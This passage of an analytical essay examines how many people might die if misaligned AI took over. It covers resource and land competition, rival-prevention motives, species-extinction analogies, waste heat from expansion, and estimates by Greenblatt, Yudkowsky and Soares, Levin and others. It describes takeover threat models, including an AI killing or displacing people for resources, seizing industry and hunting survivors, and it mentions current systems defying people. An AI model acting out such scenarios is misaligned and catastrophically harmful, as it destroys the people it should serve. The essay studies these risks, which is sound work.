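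Grace concedes that people may eventually have less to offer AIs than talking ants would have to offer people. Communication makes trade possible, but it doesn't make trade worthwhile or guarantee fair terms. People depend on honeybees for honey and pollination, yet beekeepers control their breeding, move their hives, replace their honey with cheap syrup and kill sick colonies. Thompson's autocrat might treat people similarly.

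Comparative advantage is economists' standard reason to expect trade between very unequal partners. Suppose that in one day an AI can either refine ten tonnes of zinc or do $10,000 worth of engineering, while a person can refine one tonne and do no engineering. Each tonne the AI refines costs it $1,000 of engineering, so it gains by paying a person anything less than that to refine a tonne instead. The person has a comparative advantage in zinc, even though the AI is ten times better at refining it. Thompson relies on this argument, and Salib and Goldstein expect comparative advantage to keep human work valuable for longer than many people think.

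The argument assumes that the AI cannot make another copy of itself to do the refining. If running a copy takes fewer resources than feeding a person, the AI will prefer the copy. By the earlier estimate for a hidden data centre, one copy of a leading 2026 model needs about 700 watts, which roughly 70 square metres of solar farm could supply. The world has around 2,000 square metres of cropland per person, enough to power nearly 30 copies if it were converted to solar farm. If each copy could do the person's job, the land would be far more valuable to the AI as solar farm than as cropland, even after subtracting the cost of chips and robots.

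Horses ran into this problem when cars arrived. A horse could still pull a cart, but its work was no longer worth the cost of keeping it, and the number of horses fell sharply. People might last longer because they own the land and can refuse to sell it. But ownership protects them only while the AI respects property, and courts cannot force it to do so if it is stronger than every government.

However, an AI would have little reason to start with farmland, because deserts get more sun and few people live there. If each copy of the AI needed 70 square metres, a solar farm the size of the Sahara could power about 130 billion copies. An AI that started with 1.6 million copies and doubled them every year, which is about as fast as Binder thinks a fully automated economy could grow, would fill the Sahara in less than 17 years. Competition for land might therefore pose no danger at first but become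 serious within a generation.

### Raw material and rivals

Nate Soares, who has argued for years that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, gives two reasons why an AI that was merely indifferent to people would do so. One is that people and everything they live on contain energy and matter the AI could use. It could also mine asteroids, but it would still take these resources as long as collecting them yielded more than it used up. It might also kill people indirectly, for example by surrounding the Sun with machines that captured its light, so that the Earth froze.

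Human bodies would be a poor source of energy. A body contains perhaps 150 kilowatt-hours of chemical energy, which would run one copy of the 2026 model for about nine days. All eight billion human bodies would supply less than three days of the world's present energy use. The argument is much stronger for the land and sunlight that people need, because the AI could use those for as long as it existed.

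Soares also doubts that trade would protect people for long. People keep cows because nobody can yet turn the material in a cow into something more useful. A sufficiently capable AI could take people apart and use the material to build better trading partners. *Against Coercion* mentions a related possibility from the AI safety literature. An AI could replace human civilisation with a digital copy, which would provide whatever the AI might need from people without the risks they pose or the resources they demand.

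The other reason is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which could threaten the first even if the people themselves did not. Soares thinks killing people would probably be easier for the first AI than protecting everything it owned from any rival they might create.

The patience that Thompson finds reassuring could also be a reason to worry. A patient AI has more reason to preserve people who produce something for it, but also more reason to fear small risks that last. If people had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of building a dangerous rival, the chance of their doing so within 1,000 years would be about 63%. An AI that planned to exist for millions of years would have to take that risk into account.

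But people cannot build a superintelligence without advanced chips and large data centres. An AI that had taken over could seize or destroy those and leave people their farms and houses. Soares could answer that guarding against people forever would take more effort than killing them once. But the last survivors would be very hard to find and the least able to build a rival.

An AI that feared a rival would therefore have a much better reason to take control of industry than to hunt down every human. A great many people could still die if they lost that industry, because it also supplies fertiliser, medicine and electricity. In the early years, when the danger of a rival would be greatest, the AI might still need the same chip plants that people could use to build one.

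A more capable AI could kill people more easily, but it could also more easily watch them, keep them away from computers or move somewhere they could not reach, so greater capability doesn't settle which it would choose. A self-sufficient AI that kept expanding would still want more land and sunlight, even if people were harmless. Thompson suggests that people could offer an AI that needed nothing from them something in return for doing less damage. It is hard to see what that could be, because such an AI could make or take anything they offered.

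## Comparison with the damage people do to other species

People have taken land and water from many species for other uses, and the animals that lived there died. Soares fears an AI would do the same to people. This comparison might suggest that it would be easier for an AI to destroy humanity than it is for people to destroy the living world.

Few writers make that comparison outright. Most argue about who would win, not about how hard winning would be. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* sets out the argument that people dominate other animals because they are cleverer, and AI will be cleverer than people, so people will lose control of the future. Nick Bostrom, Sam Altman and Stuart Russell have said something similar, and Carlsmith writes, "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans." He likes the intuition but admits that the logic is far from airtight.

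Two campaigners come closer to the stronger claim. PauseAI's *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI* argues that people destroy habitats as a side effect of pursuing their goals, and adds that machines need neither food nor oxygen and can work in places where people would die. Rollo, in *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat*, expects an AI's demand for materials and energy to marginalize people, as human demand has marginalized other species.

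The claim is almost certainly true, but not very informative, if destroying the living world means killing everything in it. Humanity is one species among perhaps eight million, and people could not kill the bacteria that live kilometres underground. If lasting damage is enough, the claim is probably false, because people have been causing it unintentionally for thousands of years. A more useful question is whether an AI could exterminate humanity more easily than people can exterminate an equally common and widespread animal.

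### What people have done so far

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the standard list of species at risk, had assessed about 172,600 species by late 2025. It classed about 48,600 of them, or 28%, as threatened with extinction, including roughly two-fifths of amphibians, a quarter of mammals and an eighth of birds. "Threatened" covers a wide range of risk, and in the mildest category it can mean a 10% chance of extinction within a century.

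The IUCN lists roughly 900 species as extinct since 1500, about 0.5% of those it has assessed. According to *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, fossils suggest that a species normally has about a one-in-a-million chance of dying out in any year. Over 500 years that comes to 0.05%, so even the recorded losses are ten times the normal rate. The true losses are higher, because the IUCN calls a species extinct only after thorough searches have failed to find it, and it has assessed fewer than a tenth of named species. Steinhardt relies on a 2011 review that put the loss at a few per cent of all species.

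People's dominance over other mammals is far more complete when measured by weight than by extinctions. Rollo reports that people and their livestock make up 95% of the mass of all mammals, yet under 2% of mammal species have died out since 1500 (fewer than 100 of about 6,000). If an AI treated people the same way, it would take almost all the land and wealth, and scattered groups of people would live on what was left.

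People did worse in prehistory, with much simpler tools. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, most of the large mammals of the Americas and Australia died out. Steinhardt follows a 2006 review which concluded that people were mainly responsible in many regions, although a changing climate affected the timing and perhaps the scale. The hunters killed slightly more animals than were born, which was enough to cause extinctions over several thousand years, even if no one intended them or knew they were happening.

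Steinhardt also used a 2010 study to sort about 780 endangered species by the main threat to them. The last column adds the nearest equivalent for people facing a hostile or indifferent AI.

| Main threat | Species | Share | Nearest equivalent for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat loss | 360 | 46% | Machines take the land, water and energy that people need |
| Invasive species and diseases | 250 | 32% | An engineered pandemic, or machines that multiply |
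| Hunting and fishing | 130 | 17% | Deliberate killing |
| Climate, pollution and natural disasters | 40 | 5% | Heat and pollution from industry |

Climate change has probably become a larger threat to other species since 2010. Hardly any of the damage people do to them comes from a wish to destroy a species. Even hunters mostly want meat, skins or ivory, and would be better off if the species survived.

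### Why people might be an easy target

Large animals that breed slowly have died out much more often than small ones that breed fast. A rat population with plenty of food can easily quadruple in a year, so it could lose three-quarters of its members every year without shrinking. A human population rarely grows by more than 3% a year. If something killed 5% of people every year and the survivors' numbers grew by 3%, the population would shrink by about 2% a year, falling from eight billion to 4,000 in under 700 years. A patient attacker could therefore wipe out humanity with a death rate that a rat population could easily withstand.

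Steinhardt explains that most predators never drive their prey extinct because when the prey becomes scarce, the predators starve and the prey recovers. Over many generations, the prey also evolves better defences. A predator escapes both limits if it arrives somewhere new, where the prey has no defences against it, and has other things to eat. People who reached the Americas met both conditions. When one kind of large animal became rare, they ate other animals and plants, and kept killing the rare ones whenever they met them.

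A self-sufficient AI would meet the same conditions even more fully, because it would be entirely new and would not depend on people at all. An AI that still needed human engineers would be more like a predator that eats only one species and starves if it kills too many of them.

Most people also depend on supplies that they could not replace, which few wild animals do. Artificial fertiliser helps to feed roughly half of humanity, and a large city without deliveries would run short of food within days or weeks. If farming and trade stopped everywhere, the population might eventually fall to around its level before farming began, perhaps five million. That is still more than a thousand times the few thousand people who, according to RAND's Vermeer, could revive the species. Dependence on fragile supplies therefore makes it much easier to kill most people, but only slightly easier to kill everyone.

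The case also depends on why people hold back. They need harvests, clean water and a mild climate, so they would destroy themselves if they destroyed the living world. An AI that needed none of these would lack that reason for restraint. Richards and colleagues also reason from dependence, but they conclude that a superintelligence would preserve humanity because it would recognise that AI depends on people as people depend on plants for oxygen.

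However, although people need plants, they have cleared about a third of the world's forests since the last ice age because they did not need those particular plants. An AI that needed a few million engineers and miners might be just as careless about everyone else.

People also damage other species more than their dependence on them would suggest. Someone who clears a forest gets the whole benefit of the land but bears only a tiny part of the harm. A single AI that ruled everywhere would bear all the harm from damaging anything it needed. It would therefore probably look after those things better than people do, though this would help people only if the AI needed them.

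Torres (2022), in *Would "artificial superintelligence" lead to the end of life on Earth?*, extends the argument from people to the whole biosphere. An AI given the task of curing cancer might cover the planet with laboratories, which would be as bad for beetles as for people. Soares's argument in *But why would the AI kill us* likewise applies to all sentient life on Earth. If they are right, people would die along with almost everything else because the AI could do what people cannot, not because humanity is an especially easy target.

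### Why people might be a hard target

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) notes that even people's control over the fate of other species has limits. Most of the species people have wiped out lived in one small place, such as the dodo, which lived only on Mauritius. In 2023 IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, found that invasive species had contributed to 60% of recorded extinctions. Of the extinctions caused mainly by invasive species, about 90% happened on islands. Rats, by contrast, live almost everywhere and eat almost anything, and centuries of traps and poison have not got rid of them.

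People breed as slowly as elephants but are as widespread as rats, so neither animal is a very good guide to how people would fare against a superhuman AI. Slow breeding matters most in an attack that lasts for generations, and a wide range in a sudden one.

Australia's attempt to control its rabbits shows how a widespread species can survive a very deadly attack. In 1950 the authorities released a virus that at first killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. The population fell from about 600 million to 100 million in two years. But the survivors' descendants were more resistant, and the virus became milder. By about 1990 there were at least 200 million rabbits again. People could not evolve resistance nearly as quickly, since a human generation takes more than 25 years, but they could close borders, wear masks and develop vaccines.

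According to a 2022 study that Steinhardt cites, more intelligent mammals were less likely to die out during the prehistoric extinctions. This is some evidence that intelligence helps a species survive a more capable hunter, but differences in intelligence among mammals may be a poor guide to how people would fare against a superintelligence.

Only two worldwide eradication campaigns have fully succeeded, both against diseases. Smallpox last spread naturally in 1977, and international agencies declared rinderpest, a disease of cattle, eradicated in 2011. Smallpox was an unusually easy target because it infected only people, its victims were easy to recognise, and one vaccination gave long protection. Nearly every government also helped. Polio has been harder to eradicate because most infected people spread the virus without having symptoms. A campaign that began in 1988 reduced cases by more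 than 99%, but the virus was still circulating in 2025.

An AI trying to kill everyone would face a similar problem near the end. In some ways people would be easier to find than a virus, since they are large and warm, and most of them need fields or fires. But unlike the smallpox virus, human survivors could deliberately hide and could attack the AI, for example by cutting power lines.

People have rarely put much money into eradication, however, so its poor record may partly reflect a lack of effort. The successful campaign to clear rats and mice from South Georgia treated about 1,000 square kilometres and cost about £10 million. At the same cost per square kilometre, treating all the world's land would cost roughly £1.5 trillion, less than 2% of the world's annual economic output. This comparison understates the difficulty of eradicating people, because the rats did not understand what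 was happening and no one shot at the helicopters spreading the poison. Still, an AI that controlled the world's industry could be far more thorough than people have ever been.

Human history offers a closer parallel than rats do. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a collection of historical analogies for the risks of superintelligence, includes the British colonisation of Australia. Settlers with better technology and organisation seized land from small, dispersed communities and treated their values and institutions as unimportant. Disease, violence and the loss of land caused the Aboriginal population to fall steeply for more than a century. In Tasmania, where people had less room to escape, only 47 were left in the government's settlement by 1847, though thousands of Tasmanians today have Aboriginal ancestors. Across Australia, nearly a million people are now Aboriginal or Torres Strait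 Islanders.

This fits the pattern among animals, in which a large range protects a population and a small island does not. But the settlers also wanted some Aboriginal people as workers, and some colonists objected to the killing. An AI with no use for people and no feeling for them would have neither reason to spare them.

*What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* suggests that an AI might spare people simply because they could be useful one day. It mentions wolves that leave baboons alone, but accepts that an AI's protection might resemble domestication. Like honeybees, cattle have multiplied under human control. About 1.5 billion cattle are alive today, but their wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in 1627.

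### Death as a by-product of industry

People have destroyed far more species by accident than on purpose, so an AI's factories might be more dangerous than its weapons. The closest parallel to habitat loss is the very fast growth of AI-run factories, mining and energy use after a takeover. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an article from AISafety.info, suggests that this growth might stop only when the solar system ran short of matter and energy. Humanity's wide geographic range would protect people only while there were still habitable places they could move to.

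Land would probably run out first. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts the world's energy use at 633 exajoules (EJ) a year, where one exajoule is a billion billion joules. The solar farms in the earlier examples produce about ten watts per square metre on average. To supply all 633 EJ, they would have to cover two million square kilometres, about the area of Mexico. If energy use doubled four times, they would have to cover 32 million square kilometres, twice the world's cropland. After six doublings, they would cover nearly all ice-free land.

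This would take six years at the yearly doubling that Binder described to Forethought, or about twice as long if construction was slow. In Nachtrieb and Smith's simulation, solar panels cover the Earth's surface by about 2100, even though the simulation assumes that AI's energy use grows by only 15% a year.

An AI could leave the land alone if it used fusion power or collected sunlight in space and sent the energy down. Heat would then become the problem, because nearly all the energy machines use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate that this waste heat now averages about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The greenhouse gases people have added trap about 2.7 watts per square metre.

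Waste heat becomes dangerous when it is no longer tiny compared with sunlight. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, the Earth receives about 5.47 million EJ of sunlight a year and absorbs 70% of it, or 3.83 million EJ. Today's energy use is 0.017% of the sunlight absorbed. To reach 1%, it would have to grow 60-fold, or double 5.9 times.

A warmer planet radiates more heat, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so the Earth would warm until it gave off the extra energy. Balbi and Lingam's formula for the warming can be written as

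warming = T × [(1 + f)^¼ − 1]

Here T is the present average surface temperature, 288 kelvin (15°C), and f is waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight. When f is 0.01, the warming is 288 × 0.0025, or about 0.7°C.

| Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Energy use (EJ a year) | Doublings from today | Warming before feedbacks | Years at 1.7% growth | Years if it doubles annually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
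| 0.017% (today) | 633 | 0 | 0.01°C | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 38,000 | 5.9 | 0.7°C | 240 | 6 |
| 10% | 383,000 | 9.2 | 7°C | 380 | 9 |
| 100% | 3.8 million | 12.6 | 54°C | 520 | 13 |

The 1.7% growth rate is for 2025 and comes from the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). The last column assumes that the whole economy immediately starts doubling every year. The slow start in Binder's model would add about four years to each figure.

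The formula leaves out feedbacks, so it probably underestimates the warming. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat. At 1%, waste heat would add about 2.4 watts per square metre, nearly as much as greenhouse gases do now. If the climate responded to this heat as scientists expect it to respond to greenhouse gases, it would eventually warm by close to 2°C. That would be harmful and would add to existing climate change, but it would not threaten humanity's survival.

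At 10%, the danger is much greater. Balbi and Lingam cite models in which a rapid warming of about 6°C could cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide, because species depend on one another. They also cite research suggesting that 12°C would make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for people and most other mammals. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018) estimates that this would happen when energy use reached about 12% of incoming sunlight, or 17% of what the Earth absorbs, which is less than double the level in the 10% row.

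At 100%, the average surface temperature would be nearly 70°C. By then the Earth would probably be losing its water, which Balbi and Lingam expect to begin at about 42°C of warming. Nobody could survive this by moving to a remote island.

The two hottest rows depend on technology that does not yet exist on a useful scale. The coal, oil, gas and uranium listed in Nachtrieb and Smith's table contain about 645,000 EJ, which would last 17 years at the 1% level and less than two years at the 10% level. The deuterium in the oceans could fuel fusion at even the 100% level for about four million years, but nobody has built a commercial fusion power station. Without fusion or energy from space, an AI would run out of fuel or land before it could make the Earth hot enough to boil water.

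Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfect panels would add at most 30% as much heat as fuel would for the same amount of energy. Real panels turn only about a fifth of the light into electricity, so they have to cover five times as much ground as perfect ones. They could lose their advantage over fuel in a bright desert, which would otherwise reflect much of the light.

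If an AI's activities heated the planet, the heat might become deadly to people long before it hindered the AI. People cannot survive for long in fully humid air at 35°C, while many chips can run at 80°C. The AI would still have a reason to stop before the planet became very hot, because chips have to get rid of heat, which is harder in hot surroundings.

The biggest difference between this kind of growth and the damage people have done is speed. At the present rate, people would need 240 years to reach the 1% level, and they could change course many times before then. Human expansion has also slowed by itself in many places, as families became smaller and farms produced more food from less land. An economy that doubled every year would go from covering half the land to all of it in one year.

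The comparison with other species therefore gives more reason to fear accidental destruction than a deliberate attack. Deliberately wiping out a widespread species requires finding its last members, which people have almost never managed. An expanding industry could kill people without having to find them. This would work poorly against people who could still bomb the factories, but an AI that had already taken control and no longer needed people would face no such resistance.

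To destroy humanity this way, an AI would also have to keep taking land until people had nowhere left to live. People left wild animals the mountains, deserts and swamps mainly because that land was not worth farming, and later set aside parks because some people cared about the animals. Land that is useless to a farmer may be ideal for a solar farm, so people could not count on an AI leaving them the same places. Their survival might depend on whether the AI cared about them even slightly, since it would give up very little by leaving them a small reserve.

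## How many people would die in a takeover

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about 50% of people would die on average, and that there would be a 25% chance of human extinction. The chance that an AI would care about people even slightly is central to his estimate.

The 50% is an average over many possible takeovers, so it doesn't mean that a takeover would probably kill about half of humanity. The average would also be 50% if a takeover were equally likely to kill everyone or no one. Both figures assume that a takeover has happened and don't measure how likely one is.

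They also depend on some unusual definitions. Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI alters their minds, without their informed consent, in a way they would consider as bad as dying. He doesn't count someone as dead if they agree to live on as a digital copy of their brain. He counts extinction only if the takeover causes it within 300 years.

### Why sparing people would be cheap

The largest cause of death in the estimate is industrial expansion. Greenblatt thinks it would kill everyone, perhaps by overheating the planet, if the AIs had no reason to prevent this. But they could prevent it by building factories at full speed, pausing to move people into shelters, and then resuming building. He expects this to delay them by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year.

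Because the universe is expanding, an AI that delays settling other galaxies permanently loses the chance to reach some of them. Greenblatt estimates that this delay would reduce what the AIs could eventually own by well under a billionth. A billionth of $200,000 is a fiftieth of a cent.

Greenblatt puts the chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to spare people at 85%. They might care slightly about people, or they might expect a reward from someone else who did, such as an alien civilisation they met later. He also includes acausal trade, a speculative kind of bargain in which parties who can never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do. In a comment on his essay, he tentatively attributed about 60% of the 85% to trade and 40% to the AIs' own preferences.

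A small motive might still not be enough. The AIs might be so impatient that even a month's delay seemed expensive. Several AIs might be racing one another, so that any AI that stopped to build shelters fell behind. Or they might simply never get around to it, as people and organisations often fail to do things that are cheap but unimportant to them. Greenblatt gives these problems a 20% chance of defeating a small motive, so the chance that one exists and is enough is

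0.85 × 0.80 = 68%

which he rounds to 70%. There is also perhaps a 30% chance that the AIs would have a much larger motive, worth more than a thousandth of their resources. Allowing for this, he lowers the 20% to 15%, and the result rises to 72%. In the other 28% of cases, nothing protects people from the expansion. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly, so he settles on a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. He doesn't explain the 15%, but it equals the chance that the AIs have no motive at all to spare people.

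### Deaths on the way to power

AIs might also kill people to take power, or to keep it while survivors could still threaten them. Failed takeover attempts by other AIs could add to the deaths. Greenblatt guesses that, if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, the struggle for power would kill 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction.

A very weak motive to spare people would not prevent these deaths. Suppose an AI would give up a billionth of everything it could own to shelter people. If killing a billion people would raise its chance of winning by a tenth of a percentage point, and it would get nothing if it lost, the killing would be worth a thousandth of everything it could own, a million times as much as it would give up to shelter people.

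In the comments, Greenblatt said he was partly persuaded by human coups, which usually kill only a small share of a country's people. Readers objected that coup leaders need people, and an AI would not. He replied that rulers who live off minerals need few of their citizens. But those rulers still need soldiers, miners and foreign buyers, so coups are better evidence about an AI that depends on people than about one that doesn't. He also replied, more convincingly, that an AI that builds up control gradually gains little from mass killing at any stage. Early on, the killing would provoke a stronger response, and by the end the AI would already have won.

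The AIs might also want people dead, or want to change them so drastically that Greenblatt counts it as death, though he considers this unlikely. People feature heavily in an AI's training, so it could end up with strange preferences about them.

| Cause | Chance that many people die | Chance of extinction | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | 30% |
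| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | No estimate | 5% | 25% |
| A wish to kill or remake people | 8% | 4% | No estimate |
| All causes | No estimate | 25% | 50% |

To get the total of 50%, Greenblatt starts with the 25% of cases in which everyone dies. In the other 75%, he thinks about 35% of people die on average, which adds 26 percentage points.

He doesn't show how he reached the 35%, but it fits his other figures, which imply that about 70% of people die when expansion kills many but not everyone. If the same is true of a wish to kill, and the three causes are independent, about 36% of people die in the cases that stop short of extinction. His 25% chance of extinction is slightly too high, because the three causes add up to between 19 and 23%. Expansion contributes 15 points, the takeover itself contributes 5% of the remaining 85, or about 4 points, and a wish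 to kill adds at most another 4.

The causes are probably not independent, because an AI that was willing to kill billions of people to win would also be less likely to shelter the survivors. If the same AIs tended to kill people to win and then leave the survivors without shelter, Greenblatt's inputs would produce fewer deaths on average, since fewer people would be left to die from the second cause, and more of the takeovers would kill either almost nobody or almost everyone.

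Greenblatt later raised his estimate of the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35%, and of the chance of something like extinction to about 25%. If the second figure also refers to expansion alone, the total chance of extinction becomes 29 to 33%.

### Whether a slight preference would save anyone

The estimate depends most on the 85% chance of a small motive. One reader of Greenblatt's essay found the reasoning sensible but could not put that chance above 10 to 15%. At 12%, with the other inputs unchanged, people would be unprotected from industrial expansion in about 90% of cases instead of 28%.

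Another reader questioned whether an AI that cared slightly about humanity would give up a small share of its resources to spare it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Suppose that an AI values humanity's survival as much as owning one extra star, and that sparing people would require giving up a galaxy of a hundred billion stars. Even if the galaxy is only a billionth of what the AI could own, the AI still values it a hundred billion times as much as humanity's survival.

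Greenblatt accepts that an AI with this kind of preference would not spare anyone. He predicts a different kind, in which the AI respects what existing beings want and will give up a small share of its resources to do so, however much it has. He points out that most people would not kill a planet of aliens for their resources if sparing them required giving up so little. But humans are the only example available, and nobody knows whether training would give an AI the same reluctance.

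In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that we shouldn't expect an AI to leave us sunlight just because it needs to give up very little. He considers an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap to light the Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sunlight. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be about $77, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to anyone who asks. This is a good reply to people who think an AI would spare the Earth only because it would lose so little. But Arnault presumably wouldn't kill a stranger for $77 either, which is closer to the choice the AI would face.

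Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. On the book's website, in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they call this outcome "overwhelmingly more likely" than survival. They don't claim to be certain, and compare the title to shouting "you'll die" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a doctor might conceivably save the friend.

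Their main answer to the hope that an AI would have a small motive to spare people is *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also on the website. They doubt that an AI would come to want free people to get what they want just because the idea appears in its training data. Even if it did, its other preferences would probably distort this one. People who want to preserve nature might still get rid of parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve people might similarly edit them to suit itself. Or it might grant every wish without safeguards, and humanity would die the first time someone wished for it. They conclude that an AI would have to care about people in exactly the right way, which is hard to achieve.

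This argues more strongly against a good future than against survival. In several of their examples, people are still alive, but under bad rules or in a digital world they didn't choose. Greenblatt would count some of those people as dead, which makes the disagreement look larger than it is. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* that they only "mostly" expect an AI to kill everyone, and cannot rule out that it would keep records of people. Soares told Greenblatt that an AI might conceivably sell copies of people to aliens, but that most ways of doing this would involve what people ordinarily call death.

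### Almost nobody or almost everybody

In a 2026 reply to Greenblatt on the forum LessWrong, John Clark Levin thinks a superintelligence would kill either very few people or nearly all of them. He argues that if people saw that the oceans were about to boil, they would fight back, and the AI would either lose early or exterminate them to end the threat. He adds that defences often hold for a while and then collapse. For example, hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they run out of beds, and an army can protect civilians until it loses.

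He also compares a takeover to an air accident. Most air accidents kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles leaves half the passengers alive. An AI that improved quickly might similarly spend little time at a level where it could kill half of humanity but no more.

Levin gives a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves a tiny number in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that it kills between 1 and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures include futures without a takeover. Given a takeover, he expects about 89% of people to die. He doesn't show the calculation, but one can get the same result by assuming that every takeover kills more than 1% of people and that those in the middle group kill half on average:

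(29 + 8 × 0.5) ÷ (29 + 8) = 89%

On that reading, no takeover happens in any future where few people die. If 10 of the 63 percentage points were instead takeovers that killed almost nobody, the average would fall to 33 ÷ 47, or 70%. An AI that waited until people had handed it most of their decisions might take over this way.

Levin's point about resistance is a good one if the AI has only partial power. An AI with complete control would have much less to fear from survivors, so it would have less reason to exterminate them. The comparison with air accidents is weaker, because a crash takes seconds and a takeover could take years. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people, so a disaster can kill a large share of a population without killing everyone, although nobody was directing the plague.

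Levin also doubts that a misaligned AI would carefully weigh the benefits and harms of its actions. When current systems defy people, they often seem to have slipped into a delusional or malicious character, and a more capable AI in that state might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests. If so, people would not be safe just because sparing them would take few resources.

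Most of the gap between Greenblatt and Yudkowsky and Soares therefore comes from how likely they think an AI would be to have a motive to keep people alive. Levin disagrees with Greenblatt more about the struggle for power, which Greenblatt expects to kill a quarter of people on average. Levin thinks it would usually end in either the AI's defeat or extermination. Levin also finds it hard to believe that an AI would care enough to avoid exterminating people but not enough to avoid killing billions by accident. In Greenblatt's figures for industrial expansion, only 10% of takeovers fall in that category.

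### Estimates of the overall risk

Many published figures for the risk from AI also include the chance that a dangerous AI is built and gets out of control. They differ in what they count as a disaster and what they assume, so a reader can't simply rank them.

| Source | Outcome | Assuming | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Extinction within 300 years | A takeover | 25% |
| MIRI research leaders | Extinction | No aggressive policy response soon | Over 90% |
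| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Nothing | 0.38% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | Nothing | 25% |
| Cappelen and colleagues | Extinction, near-extinction or loss of autonomy within a few thousand years | Nothing | 0.01 to 66% |

The highest figure, 90%, comes from *The Problem*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. It is MIRI's leaders' estimate of the chance of human extinction if governments don't act, and it doesn't assume a takeover. If AI could cause extinction only by taking over, they would have to put the chance of extinction after a takeover at 90% or higher.

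The lowest single estimate comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Its 169 participants included experts on threats to humanity and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range predictions. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the typical expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the typical superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Months of argument changed few minds, even though participants could earn money by persuading others.

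The outcomes of some of their shorter-range forecasts are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that both groups underestimated AI. On four measures of progress, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, and the experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

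This is a reason to distrust the 0.38% estimate, because faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe. But someone can misjudge the speed of AI progress and still be right about whether AI would kill everyone. Across all questions with known answers, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and the most accurate forecasters were about as worried about the long run as the others.

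The 2026 figure comes from people who were far more likely to be worried. Organisers surveyed the leaders and researchers who attended that year's Summit on Existential Security, a meeting about threats to humanity's survival, and 59 let the organisers publish their answers. The median was 25%, but answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question combined extinction with permanent disempowerment, so the median can't be compared directly with the superforecasters' 0.38%, even though both cover the period to 2100. One respondent put extinction alone below 10%.

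Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, offer a method instead of a single figure. They describe four ways in which humanity could survive:

1. Scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. People ban the research that would make it so.
3. Extremely powerful AIs have goals that lead them not to destroy humanity.
4. People reliably detect and disable any AI that would.

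Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of the probabilities that each one fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each of these probabilities is 50%, the result is 6.25%. If each is 90%, the result is 66%, and if each is 10%, it is 0.01%. A ninefold difference between two people's estimates for each step therefore produces a 6,561-fold difference between their results.

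Cappelen and colleagues think it is hard to defend a figure much below 5%. To get down to 5%, even someone who is 80% sure that AI will never become extremely powerful must be at least 75% sure that goals or oversight would save humanity if it did. That is a fair challenge to confident optimists, but the result depends partly on how many ways to survive the paper lists. Adding a fifth, also with a 50% chance of failure, would lower the 6.25% figure to 3.1%.

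Cappelen and colleagues also define destruction more broadly than Greenblatt does. They would say humanity had been destroyed if an AI kept people alive in shelters but allowed them no meaningful choices, whereas Greenblatt would count those people as survivors.

### Why the numbers are judgements

Nobody can calculate these probabilities from past AI takeovers, because there have been none. Greenblatt calls his essay "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative subject. In 2023, Paul Christiano estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance that one would kill most people within ten years of powerful AI arriving. The ratio of these two estimates is close to Greenblatt's 50%, but Christiano warned that he might give a figure as 50% one day and as 33% or 66% on another.

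The wording of a question can change the answer enormously. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that when the institute asked members of the public for odds, such as one in a thousand, instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. An institute employee thought the wording had probably affected the tournament's participants less, since they were more used to thinking about probabilities, but nobody had tested this.

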